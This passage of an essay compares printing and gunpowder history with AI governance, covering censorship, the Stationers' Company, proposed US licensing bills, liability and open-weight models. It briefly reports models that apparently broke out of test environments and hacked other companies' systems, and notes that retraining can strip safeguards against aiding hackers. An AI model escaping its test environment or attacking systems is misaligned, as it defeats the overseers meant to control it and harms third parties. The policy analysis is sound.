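The effects estimated in the 2012 draft shrink over time, which makes sense if the press helped to start the Reformation while politics determined where it lasted. In a footnote to that draft, Rubin reports that another statistical method gave a slightly negative effect for 1600, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The direction of his early result is therefore more convincing than the exact size of the later one.

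*A time to print, a time to reform* (Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, 2021) found that towns with a public mechanical clock were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500. Clocks needed people with fine mechanical skills, who could also run and repair a press. Boerner and colleagues also found that clocks influenced the Reformation mostly through the press. This counts against the possibility that skilled townspeople, rather than presses, brought about the Reformation, though clocks may also have had some direct influence.

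### Eisenstein and Johns on trust in print

Historians have also debated whether print had effects of its own. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that it did. Scribes introduced new mistakes each time they copied a text, whereas a printer could issue hundreds of nearly identical copies. Scholars in different countries could then refer to the same page, compare rival authorities side by side and send in corrections for the next edition. Eisenstein thought this reliability, which she called fixity, let knowledge accumulate as it never had before.

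Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that the press did not make books reliable. Early printers pirated one another's work, changed texts without permission and made many errors. Readers in seventeenth-century London had to judge whether a book's printer and bookseller were honest. On Johns's account, people made print trustworthy over generations, through reputations, trade rules and bodies such as the Stationers' Company, the guild that controlled London printing. In a 2002 exchange with Johns, Eisenstein answered that printed books were still far more uniform than handwritten ones.

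Luther's career supports both of them. Print made him famous across Germany in weeks, but so many printers issued faulty versions of his Bible translation that from 1524 the authorised edition carried special marks to show it was genuine. Rubin cites Johns only for the point that handwritten copying survived for more than a century, and replies that what mattered was the speed of printing. Speed does explain how a pamphlet reached a hundred towns, but it spread inaccurate copies just as quickly.

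The economists' results fit Johns's account better in one respect, since the printing press had different effects depending on how its owners did business. But Johns's history also shows a drawback of competition. Rivalry among printers helped Luther find a publisher, but it also gave them a reason to pirate his work. The Stationers' Company made books more dependable partly by limiting who could print.

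### Could competing AI developers do the same?

AI developers already compete somewhat as printers did. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 avoided questions on subjects that Chinese censors forbid, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The American company Perplexity saw a market for answers to those questions, and in February 2025 it released a version of the model retrained to give them. A developer that depends on a government's contracts or goodwill is in the position of a city printer, and its users are better off if they can turn to a competitor without such ties.

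Some of the conditions that let competition among printers spread dissent in the sixteenth century are weaker now. Germany had dozens of printing cities under many different rulers, so a pamphlet banned in one place could be printed in another. Most leading AI developers are in the United States or China, so those two governments could restrict nearly all of them. Many AI products can also depend on just a few models. Cursor's flagship model, for example, was a version of Moonshot's. If several companies build on the same model, or train their own on a rival's answers, their products may have the same blind spots.

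Answers from an AI model are also harder to contest than books. Everyone who bought a Luther pamphlet read much the same words, and Catholic writers could buy a copy and print a reply. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user in private. If it misleads people about an election, its maker's rivals may never see the answers. Competition would do more to correct such errors if researchers regularly asked every major model the same questions and published the results.

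The biggest difference between printing and AI is that AI systems can act. A pamphlet could call for monasteries to close, but a council or a crowd had to close them, and they could argue about it first. An AI agent with access to a computer network can carry out an attack as well as describe one. Retraining can remove a model's political censorship, but also the safeguards that stop it from helping hackers. With both printing and AI, one willing supplier is enough, which helped dissenters whom every other printer had turned away but is dangerous when the customer wants a cyberattack.

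Competition among developers could therefore help stop any one company or government from deciding what people may read and discuss. But it is a poor check on dangerous uses, because a developer that refuses them may lose customers to one that does not. The leading developers could agree to withhold models that can build cyberattack tools, but each could gain by breaking the agreement, as members of the printers' syndicates could.

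## How print was regulated and how toleration followed

Many of the printers who found a market in Luther's work were breaking the law. Church authorities in parts of Germany had begun to require approval of books in the 1480s, and in May 1515 Pope Leo X extended the requirement to all of western Christendom. Nobody could legally print a book until an examiner had read it and signed an approval. In Rome the examiners were the pope's vicar and his official theologian, and elsewhere they were the local bishop and inquisitor. They had to decide without delay and charge nothing. A printer who ignored the rule could have the edition burned, be excommunicated, be banned from the trade for a year and be fined 100 ducats, about six times the price of the Padua baker's press.

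Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, treats this decree as a precedent for AI in the Brookings essay. Wheeler reasons that Leo turned to the technology's output because the technology itself had spread too widely to control. He calls the attempt "ham-handed" but thinks regulators should likewise oversee AI's effects, through audits and transparency, because they can't dictate the behaviour of thousands of separate models. The decree is an odd model for that advice because it applied before a book had any effects. It also needed a willing bishop and ruler in every printing town, so it achieved very little in Wittenberg, where Luther's own prince protected him.

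The Church also tried to stop people from reading books it had failed to keep out of print. Pope Paul IV issued the first Index of Forbidden Books for the whole Church in 1559, and a somewhat milder version followed in 1564. Inquisitors used the Index to search bookshops and shipments. Owners could keep some books if they inked out the offending passages. In 1620 Rome published a list of corrections to Copernicus's book on the motion of the Earth. The astronomer Owen Gingerich spent decades examining surviving copies and found that owners in Italy had corrected more than half of theirs, while owners elsewhere had corrected hardly any. Thomas James, the first librarian of the Bodleian Library at Oxford, used the Index as a guide to what to buy. Galileo, whom the Inquisition had forbidden to publish, had his last great work printed in Protestant Leiden in 1638.

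### The Stationers' bargain

England restricted texts before it had printing presses. Harvey (2005), in *Law and the Regulation of Communications Technologies*, begins with the Constitutions of Oxford of 1407, church rules that forbade unapproved translations of the Bible into English. William Tyndale evaded them by printing his New Testament in the German city of Worms in 1526, and merchants smuggled it into England in bales of cloth. Tyndale was strangled and burned near Brussels ten years later, but, as The Preamble's *The Next Enlightenment* recounts, the authorities could no longer suppress his translation. Within three years of his death, Henry VIII had ordered parish churches to buy an English Bible that drew heavily on it.

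In 1557 Mary I gave the crown a better way to control printing by granting a royal charter to the Stationers' Company of London. "Stationer" then meant anyone in the book trade, as the historian Ian Gadd explains. Under the charter, only the Company's members and a few people with special royal grants could print. In return, the Company enforced the rules without the crown paying for it. Its officers searched workshops, seized illegal books and could imprison the people who made them. A member who entered a title in the Company's register gained the sole right to print it, which gave him a reason to report secret presses. Churchmen read the manuscripts before printing began.

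The Stationers were keener to catch people who pirated books than people who printed heresy. In 1588 and 1589 Puritans using the name Martin Marprelate printed a series of mocking attacks on the bishops, on a press they moved from one country house to another. Others had their books printed in the Netherlands. Robertson's *Censorship and Conflict in Seventeenth-Century England* describes a "censorship contest" in which writers learned to exploit gaps in the licensing system.

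The system also depended on the Star Chamber, the royal court that punished offenders. Parliament abolished the court in 1641, shortly before the civil war, and the number of titles published rose from under a thousand in 1640 to about four thousand in 1642. Parliament restored licensing in 1643. The poet John Milton attacked the new rule in *Areopagitica*, which he published without a licence, but by 1651 he was checking a newspaper for the republican government.

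### From licences to lawsuits

After the monarchy returned, the Licensing Act of 1662 required every printed item to have a licence and be registered at Stationers' Hall, according to *The Object of Copyright*. Judges licensed law books, secretaries of state licensed books on history and politics, and bishops licensed most of the rest. The Act also aimed to cut the number of master printers in London to twenty. Other laws set the penalties for the worst offences. In 1664 the government executed the printer John Twyn for treason for printing a book that defended rebellion, though he had not written it.

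The Act was temporary, so Parliament had to keep renewing it. *Digital Britain and the return of the Stationer's Company* (Concurrent Media, 2010) recounts that when the Act was due to expire in 1693, printers anxious to keep their monopolies lobbied for an extension and got only two years. The philosopher John Locke wrote a memorandum against renewal for a friend in the House of Commons. He complained that the Stationers' monopoly made scholarly books expensive and poor in quality, and saw no reason why people should not print what they were free to say, and answer for it afterwards. In 1695 the Commons sent the Lords eighteen objections to the Act. These concerned monopoly, fees, searches of houses, and crates of imported books that nobody could open until the right officials arrived, but none appealed to freedom of the press as a principle.

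Licensing ended largely because it was a nuisance to business. After it ended, printers set up in provincial towns, and London had a daily newspaper by 1702. The booksellers had lost their monopoly and spent fifteen years petitioning for a new one. The Statute of Anne, which took effect in 1710, gave them less than they wanted. It granted the author of a new book, or whoever bought the right from the author, the exclusive right to print it for fourteen years, with another fourteen if the author was still alive. Booksellers still registered titles at Stationers' Hall to protect their property, but registration no longer involved a censor's approval.

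The state could still punish people for what they published. Daniel Defoe stood in the pillory in 1703 for a satire on religious persecution, and a year later he published an essay against licensing. He wanted the law to define clearly what was forbidden and to hold the seller responsible for any book that named no author, printer or bookseller. Liability could be as harsh as licensing. In 1719 the government hanged John Matthews, a teenage printer, for a pamphlet supporting the exiled Stuart claimant to the throne. Until 1792 judges, rather than juries, usually decided whether a text was a criminal libel. But a dissenting work could at least reach readers before anyone was prosecuted for it.

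### Who shaped the rules

In *Understanding technology regulation through history*, Cinar (2025), a doctoral candidate in law at McGill University, looks for patterns in how England regulated printing from the 1470s to 1710. Cinar finds that regulators supported printing until it threatened their interests and then restricted it, and that the rules came from bargaining between interest groups. In this account, once the state and the Stationers had formed an alliance, only outside shocks, including the period's political instability, could correct the result. Cinar calls economic power the "determinant factor" throughout.

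In McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025), Cinar draws two lessons from the regulation of print. Influencing the rules required both money and a direct stake in the technology, and preventing monopoly and censorship required the involvement of a wide range of interests. The first requirement made the second harder to meet, because the people whose involvement would have helped often could not afford to take part. Cinar says that today's technology giants influence the governance of AI much as economic power shaped the rules for print.

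Cinar's claim about economic power fits 1557 better than 1695. In 1695 the Stationers were the richest organised interest in the trade and lobbied hard for renewal, but they lost. They did better in 1710 but still did not get the perpetual rights many of them wanted. Cinar relies mainly on other scholars' work, does not assume that officials enforced the laws consistently, and offers the history as a way to notice recurring patterns rather than as a set of prescriptions.

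### Why rival churches settled for coexistence

Failed censorship helps to explain why dissent survived, but a government that could not silence dissenters could still refuse to tolerate them. In the Holy Roman Empire, the German and neighbouring territories under an elected emperor, legal coexistence came after war. Emperor Charles V defeated the Protestant princes in 1547 and tried to bring their churches back towards Catholic practice. The princes recovered, allied with France and forced him to negotiate. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 let each prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory. Subjects who disagreed with the choice could sell their property and leave. The peace did not protect Calvinists.

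The settlement broke down in the Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618 and killed perhaps five million people, most of them through disease and hunger. The more detailed Peace of Westphalia of 1648 added Calvinists to the recognised churches and, in most of the Empire, restored church property and public worship to their state at the start of 1624. A prince who converted could no longer require his subjects to convert too. When the Empire's assembly considered religious matters, Catholics and Protestants met separately and both had to agree, so neither could outvote the other.

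Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that printing "led to civil wars and uprisings against the established order" and helped bring about the peace of 1648, according to the broadcasting trade site NAB Amplify. He expects widely available AI to be at least as destabilising.

The timing suggests that military stalemate was the direct cause of toleration. Whenever one side thought it was winning, it withdrew toleration. Charles did so after 1547, and in 1629 Emperor Ferdinand II, with his armies ahead, ordered Protestants to return church lands they had held for decades. In France, Henry IV granted Protestants legal protection in 1598. Louis XIV revoked it in 1685, when the country had as many presses as in 1598 but the Protestants no longer had an army. In Bohemia, toleration came when printing had barely arrived. Followers of the reformer Jan Hus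 beat off repeated crusades between 1420 and 1431, and in 1485 the kingdom's Catholics and moderate Hussites agreed to treat each other as equals.

Print kept the Protestant cause alive after the defeat of 1547, until the princes were ready to fight again. The city of Magdeburg refused the emperor's religious terms, and its printers issued hundreds of works against them while his allies besieged the town. Competition among printers had also helped to spread the Reformation. The press therefore probably made it much harder for either side to win, and the settlements came when both sides had accepted that they couldn't.

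### The Ottoman delay

Opponents of AI regulation often cite the Ottoman Empire, which they say harmed itself by banning the printing press. Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, warned that countries that overregulate AI could decline as the empire did after refusing to adopt printing, Hetzner (2023) reported. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that a ban made the Ottomans miss the Renaissance, the scientific revolution and the Enlightenment, according to *Artificial Intelligence, the Printing Press, and the Ottomans*.

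Jewish refugees from Spain were printing in Hebrew in Constantinople by 1493, and Armenian and Greek presses followed. But no Muslim ran a lasting press for Turkish books until Ibrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-born official, published his first book in 1729. The sultan's permission covered dictionaries, history and science but not religious works, which scribes continued to copy.

The Ottoman ban on printing is doubtful. Many histories say that Sultan Bayezid II outlawed printing in the 1480s and that Selim I renewed the order in 1515, on pain of death, but nobody has produced either decree. Kathryn Schwartz's *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) traces the story through European authors who largely repeated one another. Printing may have spread slowly for commercial reasons, since scribes met much of the demand, Arabic script needed a large and costly set of type, and Müteferrika left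 many unsold books when he died. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2012), by Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin, puts more weight on politics. It argues that sultans drew legitimacy from religious scholars, whose position cheap books would have weakened, whereas gunpowder strengthened the sultans, who adopted it quickly.

If there was no general ban, the Ottomans are poor evidence that regulation ruins a country. They show that a government can slow a technology for a long time when its potential users aren't demanding it. No government can count on such low demand for AI now, because American companies are already building products on free AI models. The Ottoman case also weakens the case for a link between print and coexistence. For centuries, while most Muslim readers used handwritten books, Orthodox Christians, Armenians and Jews kept their own religious authorities under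 the sultans, though they paid heavier taxes and had lower legal status than Muslims.

### Approving AI models before release

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the US Congress on 3 December 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would license advanced AI much as the Act of 1662 licensed books, by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this requirement as formalising what the Trump administration was already doing in practice.

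The two rival proposals were a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, and a revised FRONTIER Act, by Representative Lori Trahan. All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed.

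Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the Act is closer to the Index than to the decree of 1515.

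| Measure | Who examines the model | Approval before release | Other main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Independent verification organisations | Required | Government can block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release | Liability to third parties; limits on how fast capabilities grow |
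| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Government can block dangerous models |
| EU AI Act (in force) | The provider, with Commission evaluations where needed | Not required | Withdrawal, recall and fines |

Licensing is easier when there are few firms to watch. The Act of 1662 tried to reduce the number of printers in London to twenty. The number of leading AI developers is already small because data centres are expensive. According to Capitol Releases, supporters of an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act said it covered only a "handful of companies". No bishop could have stationed staff at every press in Germany, but a regulator could do so at each of these companies.

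An AI evaluator's job is harder than a licenser's was, because a licenser could read a whole manuscript but an evaluator can only sample what a model will do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that would let a developer release its model if the government's evaluators missed a deadline. Such a check would work only as well as the evaluators' staffing and tools allowed. Without a deadline, a short-staffed office would hold up every release, the sort of delay the Commons resented in 1695.

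Unlike a manuscript in the printer's shop, an AI model can also do damage before anyone outside the company has used it, so approval at release, as for books, would sometimes come too late. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs cites models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. The SAFE draft would therefore have evaluators test a model before its developer uses it internally.

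Licensing could also tempt the leading developers into something like the Stationers' bargain. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models before the EU finished its AI Act. An established company can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a new one. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports a confidential draft in which Anthropic proposed that the government block only models threatening more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic was proposing a narrow government power, hardly a monopoly, but the proposal fits Cinar's finding that those with money and a direct stake get to shape the rules. The White House's AI task force has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, so the companies will choose who inspects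 them.

American law inherited the English aversion to licensing the press. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether a model's weights count as speech but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. The Supreme Court gave an example of such protections in a 1965 film censorship case, which required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen and carry the burden of proof there. Leo X had also told his examiners to be prompt, but a printer they refused had no independent court to turn to.

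### Liability and downloadable models

The SAFE draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. In October, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Trahan has proposed a separate CLAIM Act to make it easier for those harmed to sue. Liability means the government doesn't have to foresee every danger, and it gives developers a reason to look for dangers that no evaluator has thought of.

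Liability works only if the victim can find the responsible party and that party can pay. Defoe wanted a name on every book so that the responsible party could be found. A large American developer is easy to find and could pay for most accidents, but no company could fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed thousands of people. When a criminal runs an altered copy of a free model, the victim may never learn whose model it was. If the developer is in China, the victim may be unable to collect an American judgment.

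Licensing has the same weakness. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) observes that Chinese laboratories are now the default source of open-weight models worldwide. An American licence would not bind them, just as the Stationers' charter did not bind printers in Amsterdam. Tyndale's Bibles had to pass through English ports, where officials could burn the copies they caught, but model weights do not pass through ports. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help at the right chokepoints. A government could also forbid businesses to use unapproved models. This would not stop criminals, though large companies would mostly obey, as did the Italian owners who inked out passages in their copies of Copernicus.

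Licensing therefore does the most good while only a few closed models have a dangerous ability. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British government estimate that open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up in hacking. A six-month review could hold back an American model until anyone could download a foreign one with much the same ability.

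The SAFE draft has a longer delay. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If free models keep trailing closed ones in hacking ability by the same amount, they will by then match closed models due for release about a year from now.

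## How gunpowder rewarded states that could tax

The English crown left the policing of printers to a guild partly because it had few paid officials, which was normal in sixteenth-century Europe. Kings collected little tax, hired mercenaries for their wars, and shared power with nobles against whom they could barely enforce the law. By 1780 several monarchies had permanent armies, salaried officials and far more money. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) puts the combined yearly revenue of Europe's major powers at 214 tons of silver in 1500 and 4,400 tons in 1780.

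Population growth accounts for part of that increase. To adjust for it and for differences in wealth, the two economists measure tax pressure, or revenue per person in days of an urban worker's wages. It rose from 1.5 days' wages a year to 15.5 in England and fell from 1.7 to 1.5 in the Ottoman Empire. They think gunpowder helps explain both the general rise and the divergence, because it made war so expensive that rulers who could tax pulled ahead and many of the others fell behind.

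### From broken walls to tax collectors

Parker's *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?* (2022) dates the first artillery that could smash down walls to the 1430s and the fortresses that could withstand it to the 1520s. Between those dates, castles that had once held out for a year could fall within hours. Against the new bastioned fortresses, an attacker usually had to surround the town and starve it out.

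Starving out a town took far more soldiers than knocking down a castle wall. Parker (1976), in *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660*, attributes the first major increase in army size, in the 1530s, to these sieges. Wars also lasted longer, because an army that won a battle still had to take every fortress in the province. In the 1670s the soldier and statesman Roger Boyle reckoned there were twenty sieges for every battle.

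Rulers could find the men because foot soldiers had become cheap to equip. Swiss pikemen had beaten armoured cavalry in the 1470s, and a pikeman's equipment cost little more than a week of his wages. Firearms then made soldiers more expensive to train. A musket took a long time to reload, so in 1594 Willem Lodewijk of Nassau, a commander in the Dutch army, described a drill in which the front rank fired and walked to the back to reload while the next rank fired. The soldiers behind had to stand fast while the men in front seemed to retreat, and Dutch troops practised the drill daily. A ruler who sent trained men home after each campaign lost the money he had spent training them, so he had a reason to keep the army together all year.

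An army of 50,000 needed 50,000 loaves of bread a day, besides carts, tents and pay. Military costs regularly took 80% or more of government spending, and in wartime they often exceeded all tax revenue, so rulers borrowed the difference. Spain pledged up to ten years of future revenue to its lenders and still left its soldiers unpaid for months or even years, so they mutinied repeatedly. The Dutch Republic spent about 13 million florins a year on its war with Spain in the 1620s and 19 million in the 1640s without a mutiny. It always paid its lenders on time, and in an emergency it could borrow a million florins at 3% interest within two days. England adopted Dutch methods after 1689 and could then keep 90,000 men fighting abroad for years.

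At first rulers bought much of their military force from private suppliers. Between 1631 and 1634 about 300 contractors were raising troops in Germany. Some were minor gentry with a single company, while Albrecht von Wallenstein supplied the emperor with entire armies. Over time, war departments replaced these middlemen and dealt with the soldiers directly. This shift from private to public armies was the main control that followed gunpowder in Europe. It came with almost constant war, as at least one great power was fighting in about 95% of the years between 1500 and 1700.

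The public armies grew very unevenly, as figures collected by Gennaioli and Voth show.

| State | Soldiers and sailors, 1550 | Soldiers and sailors, 1780 |
|---|---|---|
| England | 66,000 | 188,000 |
| France | 57,000 | 268,000 |
| Austria | 9,000 | 253,000 |
| Spain | 163,000 | 126,000 |
| Ottoman Empire | 140,000 | 150,000 |

### When war makes it worth building a state

Medieval rulers also fought constantly but did not build strong states. Gennaioli and Voth argue that this was because money did not yet matter enough for winning wars. They set out this explanation in a model of two rulers who may go to war.

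Each ruler first decides how much of the country to bring under central tax collection. In every district, a local lord has been keeping the taxes, and the ruler must buy him off or crush him. The ruler starts with the lords who resist least, so each additional district costs more than the last. If war then breaks out, both rulers spend their current revenue on fighting. The winner collects the revenue of both countries in the next period, and the loser gets nothing.

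If the armies are the same size, a ruler with revenue R_H beats one with revenue R_F with probability

R_H^λ / (R_H^λ + R_F^λ).

The exponent λ, the *money sensitivity* of war, measures how strongly revenue affects the chance of winning. At λ = 0, revenue makes no difference and each ruler has a 50% chance of winning. If one ruler has twice as much revenue as the other, the formula gives the richer ruler a 2/(2 + 1), or 67%, chance at λ = 1. That chance is 59% at λ = 0.5 and 8/9, or 89%, at λ = 3.

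The threat of war can either weaken or strengthen a ruler's reason to tax. Suppose one of two equally matched rulers could raise one more unit of revenue in each of two periods. In peace he would keep both units. In war he would spend the first on his army and keep the second only if he won, which happens half the time, so he would expect to lose 1.5 of the 2 units. But the extra money would also improve his chance of winning everything, a gain worth λ/2 units, where λ measures how strongly money affects who wins. This gain exceeds the loss, giving him more reason to tax than in peace, only if λ is above 3.

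In the model's notation, each of the two rulers raises

R = (1/c) × [1 + θ(λ − 3)/4],

where θ is the probability of war and c measures how hard it is to overcome opposition at home. With no risk of war, revenue is simply 1/c. The last column below applies the formula to a 50% risk.

| λ | Chance that a ruler with twice the revenue wins | Revenue of two equal rulers facing a 50% risk of war, compared with certain peace |
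|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 31% lower |
| 1 | 67% | 25% lower |
| 3 | 89% | The same |
| 5 | 97% | 25% higher |

The threat of war does not always strengthen states, contrary to the usual view. When money has little effect on who wins (low λ), a ruler who builds up his treasury mostly makes himself a more attractive target. The poorer ruler then gains by attacking, because he has a fair chance of capturing a large prize. When money has a large effect (high λ), the richer ruler gains by attacking.

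The threshold of 3 holds only where an even balance exists between the two rulers, because once λ is above 1 the model no longer guarantees that they settle on a stable pair of choices. For high values of λ, Gennaioli and Voth use a simplified version in which the chance of winning rises linearly with the difference in revenue. In that version, the threat of war encourages a ruler to build up the state once λ passes three-quarters of c. As λ rises, a ruler whose lords are weak reaches that point earlier than one whose lords are strong.

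When λ is between the two rulers' thresholds, the cohesive state builds up its capacity to tax while the divided one holds back. If the divided state is also less effective on the battlefield, a further rise in λ can make its ruler reduce his revenue. This is rational, because extra taxes would mean costly fights with the nobles and only slightly improve his odds of winning, and the enemy would probably end up with the money anyway.

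### What 374 battles can show

Gennaioli and Voth collected the results of 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800 to check whether money became more important to winning. Before 1650, the richer side won less than half the time, and a bigger revenue advantage did not improve its chances. After 1650, the richer side won more often than its opponent, and its chances improved as its advantage grew.

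That contrast is weaker in the statistical analysis, which also allows for population, allies and whether the battle was at sea. Only 257 battles had the necessary data, and the separate estimates use 38 from before 1650 and 215 from after. The estimated effect of revenue is 0.45 for the early period, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and 0.62 for the later one, which is statistically significant only at the loosest conventional level. The difference between the two is well within the margin of error. When Gennaioli and Voth leave out battles in which either side had allies, the early estimate is the higher one, but it is based on only 22 battles.

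The data also exclude sieges, which makes the battles an imperfect test. If Boyle was even roughly right about the ratio of sieges to battles, most of the fighting that made war expensive is missing. Money may have decided sieges long before 1650, but it is just as possible that well-built fortresses let poor defenders hold off rich attackers.

The tax records support the idea of divergence somewhat better. Gennaioli and Voth grouped states by how divided they were, based on size, ethnic mix and the number of independent states that had occupied their territory in 1300. In divided states, tax pressure fell in about one in eight half-centuries before 1650 and in a third of them afterward. In cohesive states, the share rose from zero to one in eight. But when money became more important to winning wars (a rise in λ), revenue tended to rise in both groups, about two and a half times as strongly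 in the cohesive one. Most divided states therefore fell behind but continued to compete.

These findings come from only 53 observations of states in different periods, and Gennaioli and Voth measure ethnic mix using data on modern countries, after centuries of war and migration had changed their populations. They say they are testing whether the correlations fit their theory, not trying to identify causes. Rising incomes after the Black Death may also have given rulers more to spend on war, though incomes rose much less than taxes did.

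### The argument over a military revolution

The debate among historians began in Belfast in 1955, when Michael Roberts gave a lecture called "The Military Revolution, 1560–1660". Roberts thought the revolution began with new tactics. Dutch and Swedish commanders replaced huge squares of pikemen with smaller units that fired in volleys. These units needed drill, and drilled soldiers were worth keeping permanently. Better soldiers made more ambitious campaigns possible, and those campaigns required larger armies, which put a heavier burden on society.

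In 1976 Parker accepted that armies had grown enormously but rejected Roberts's explanation that new tactics were the cause. Emperor Charles V had 55,000 men at the siege of Metz in 1552, and the Spanish army in the Netherlands had 86,000 in 1574, when Maurice of Nassau, the supposed pioneer of those tactics, was six years old. Fortresses fit the timing of the growth better. Parker also noticed that armies stopped growing in the middle of the sixteenth century, because no government could pay or supply a larger force, and that later surges in size coincided with waves of administrative reform. War may therefore have pushed rulers to tax, and stronger administrations may in turn have made bigger wars possible.

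Parker has since defended the theory against several claims that it was dead. In the 2022 essay he withdraws the term *trace italienne*, which historians had used for decades to mean the bastioned fortress. He had thought it was a sixteenth-century expression, but it seems to have first appeared in his own 1972 book. He now describes gunpowder artillery, the new fortresses, larger armies and volley fire as separate innovations that came together in 1632 at the battle of Lützen, where both sides drew up musketeers in ranks.

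Jeremy Black, in *European Warfare 1494-1660 and the Military Revolution*, warns that the concept of a military revolution distracts historians from regions outside the supposed core, such as the British Isles and Eastern Europe. He has also argued that the most important changes came either in the Middle Ages or after 1660. The later date would fit Gennaioli and Voth's finding that richer powers began to win consistently only after 1650, but it would mean that the fortresses took more than a century to have their full effect.

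The American sociologist Charles Tilly made the broader claim that "war made the state, and the state made war". His *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* compares rulers to racketeers, who sell protection against dangers they partly create. To pay for wars against foreign rivals, a king disarmed rivals at home and taxed everyone else. The tax offices and courts he set up to do this outlasted the wars. In Tilly's account, nobody planned the modern state, and popular resistance forced its rulers to accept some limits. Schenoni writes in *Bringing War Back In* that research in fields from anthropology to economic theory has largely validated the link between war and the state.

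The political scientist Scott Abramson thinks trade and fertile land did more than war to shape Europe's political map. He mapped European borders from 1100 to 1790 and found that the typical state became smaller and that large states were more likely than small ones to disappear. But many states disappeared peacefully, through marriage and inheritance. In wartime, small states were more likely to disappear, as Tilly's theory predicts.

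J. C. Sharman objects that the theory gives Europe too much importance. In *Myths of military revolution* (2018), he argues that the features of the military revolution were missing from Europe's early overseas expeditions, which depended on local allies and on deference to powerful Asian rulers. His argument is mainly about conquest, but he also doubts that constant war created the modern European state. Parker's own examples give Sharman some support. Ottoman infantry were drilling to fire in ranks by 1595, and a Chinese manual of the 1630s illustrates musketeers doing the same. Parker replies that neither led to battles like Lützen, but the examples still show similar weapons and drill under very different kinds of government.

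### Poland, the Ottomans, China and Japan

Poland fits the model best. It had cannon and muskets like its neighbours, but its assembly of nobles, the sejm, required unanimity, which defeated attempts at reform. Polish revenue was half of England's in 1500 and about 5% of it in 1780. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the whole country among themselves between 1772 and 1795. Gunpowder made the nobles' veto much more dangerous to keep, though it was not the reason they had acquired it.

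The Ottoman Empire is harder to explain. The sultans had a standing infantry before most European kings did, and their guns had helped them take Constantinople. Yet they left existing taxes in place in the lands they conquered, and over time some provinces became effectively self-governing. Gennaioli and Voth suggest that the empire needed less revenue because it faced nomads, against whom gunpowder was much less effective. But the Ottomans also fought Austria repeatedly, and Austria's forces grew 28-fold between 1550 and 1780. The empire's size and diversity are probably a better explanation. The empire outlived Poland by more than a century, so a state that fell behind in taxation could still survive for a long time.

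China shows that a strong state did not require gunpowder. The state of Qin registered its households, taxed and conscripted peasants through appointed officials, and conquered all its rivals about a thousand years before anyone discovered gunpowder. Gennaioli and Voth list China's Warring States period, from 475 to 221 BC, among the times when frequent war failed to produce capable, centralised states, but it is a doubtful example because Qin became such a state during that period.

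The Ming emperors, who ruled a unified China from 1368 to 1644, had plenty of guns but kept taxes low. Their officials stayed out of the villages, and many districts resubmitted old tax figures as new returns. The emperors had little reason to change this because they faced few serious foreign threats for most of the period. HistoryNet notes that China was far too strong for Europeans to challenge on land, since the few hundred soldiers they could have sent would have made no difference. Low taxes became a problem in the dynasty's last years, when it had to fight Manchu armies and large rebellions at the same time and could not pay its troops.

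Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war. Warlords had them made in large numbers, and three successive leaders used them, along with alliances and ordinary infantry, to unite the country. The last of the three, Tokugawa Ieyasu, became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603. The Tokugawa shoguns limited each lord to one castle and made the lords spend alternate years in the capital, leaving their families there as hostages. These measures kept the peace for over two centuries. But the lords kept their own soldiers and collected their own taxes, while the shogun taxed only his own lands. With the wars over, he had little need for a national tax system.

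Whether gunpowder centralised a state therefore depended on other conditions. It did so most reliably where a ruler faced well-armed rivals for generations and was strong enough to overcome the nobles at home. In Japan, the government controlled private armies without taxing their owners or abolishing the armies.

### Could compute play the part of revenue?

Compute resembles tax revenue in that it is expensive, has many uses, and usually gives better results in larger amounts. If advantages in war, intelligence or industry came to depend on compute, λ could represent its effect on a state's chance of prevailing. It would then matter whether λ is rising, but there is no record of battles from which to estimate it.

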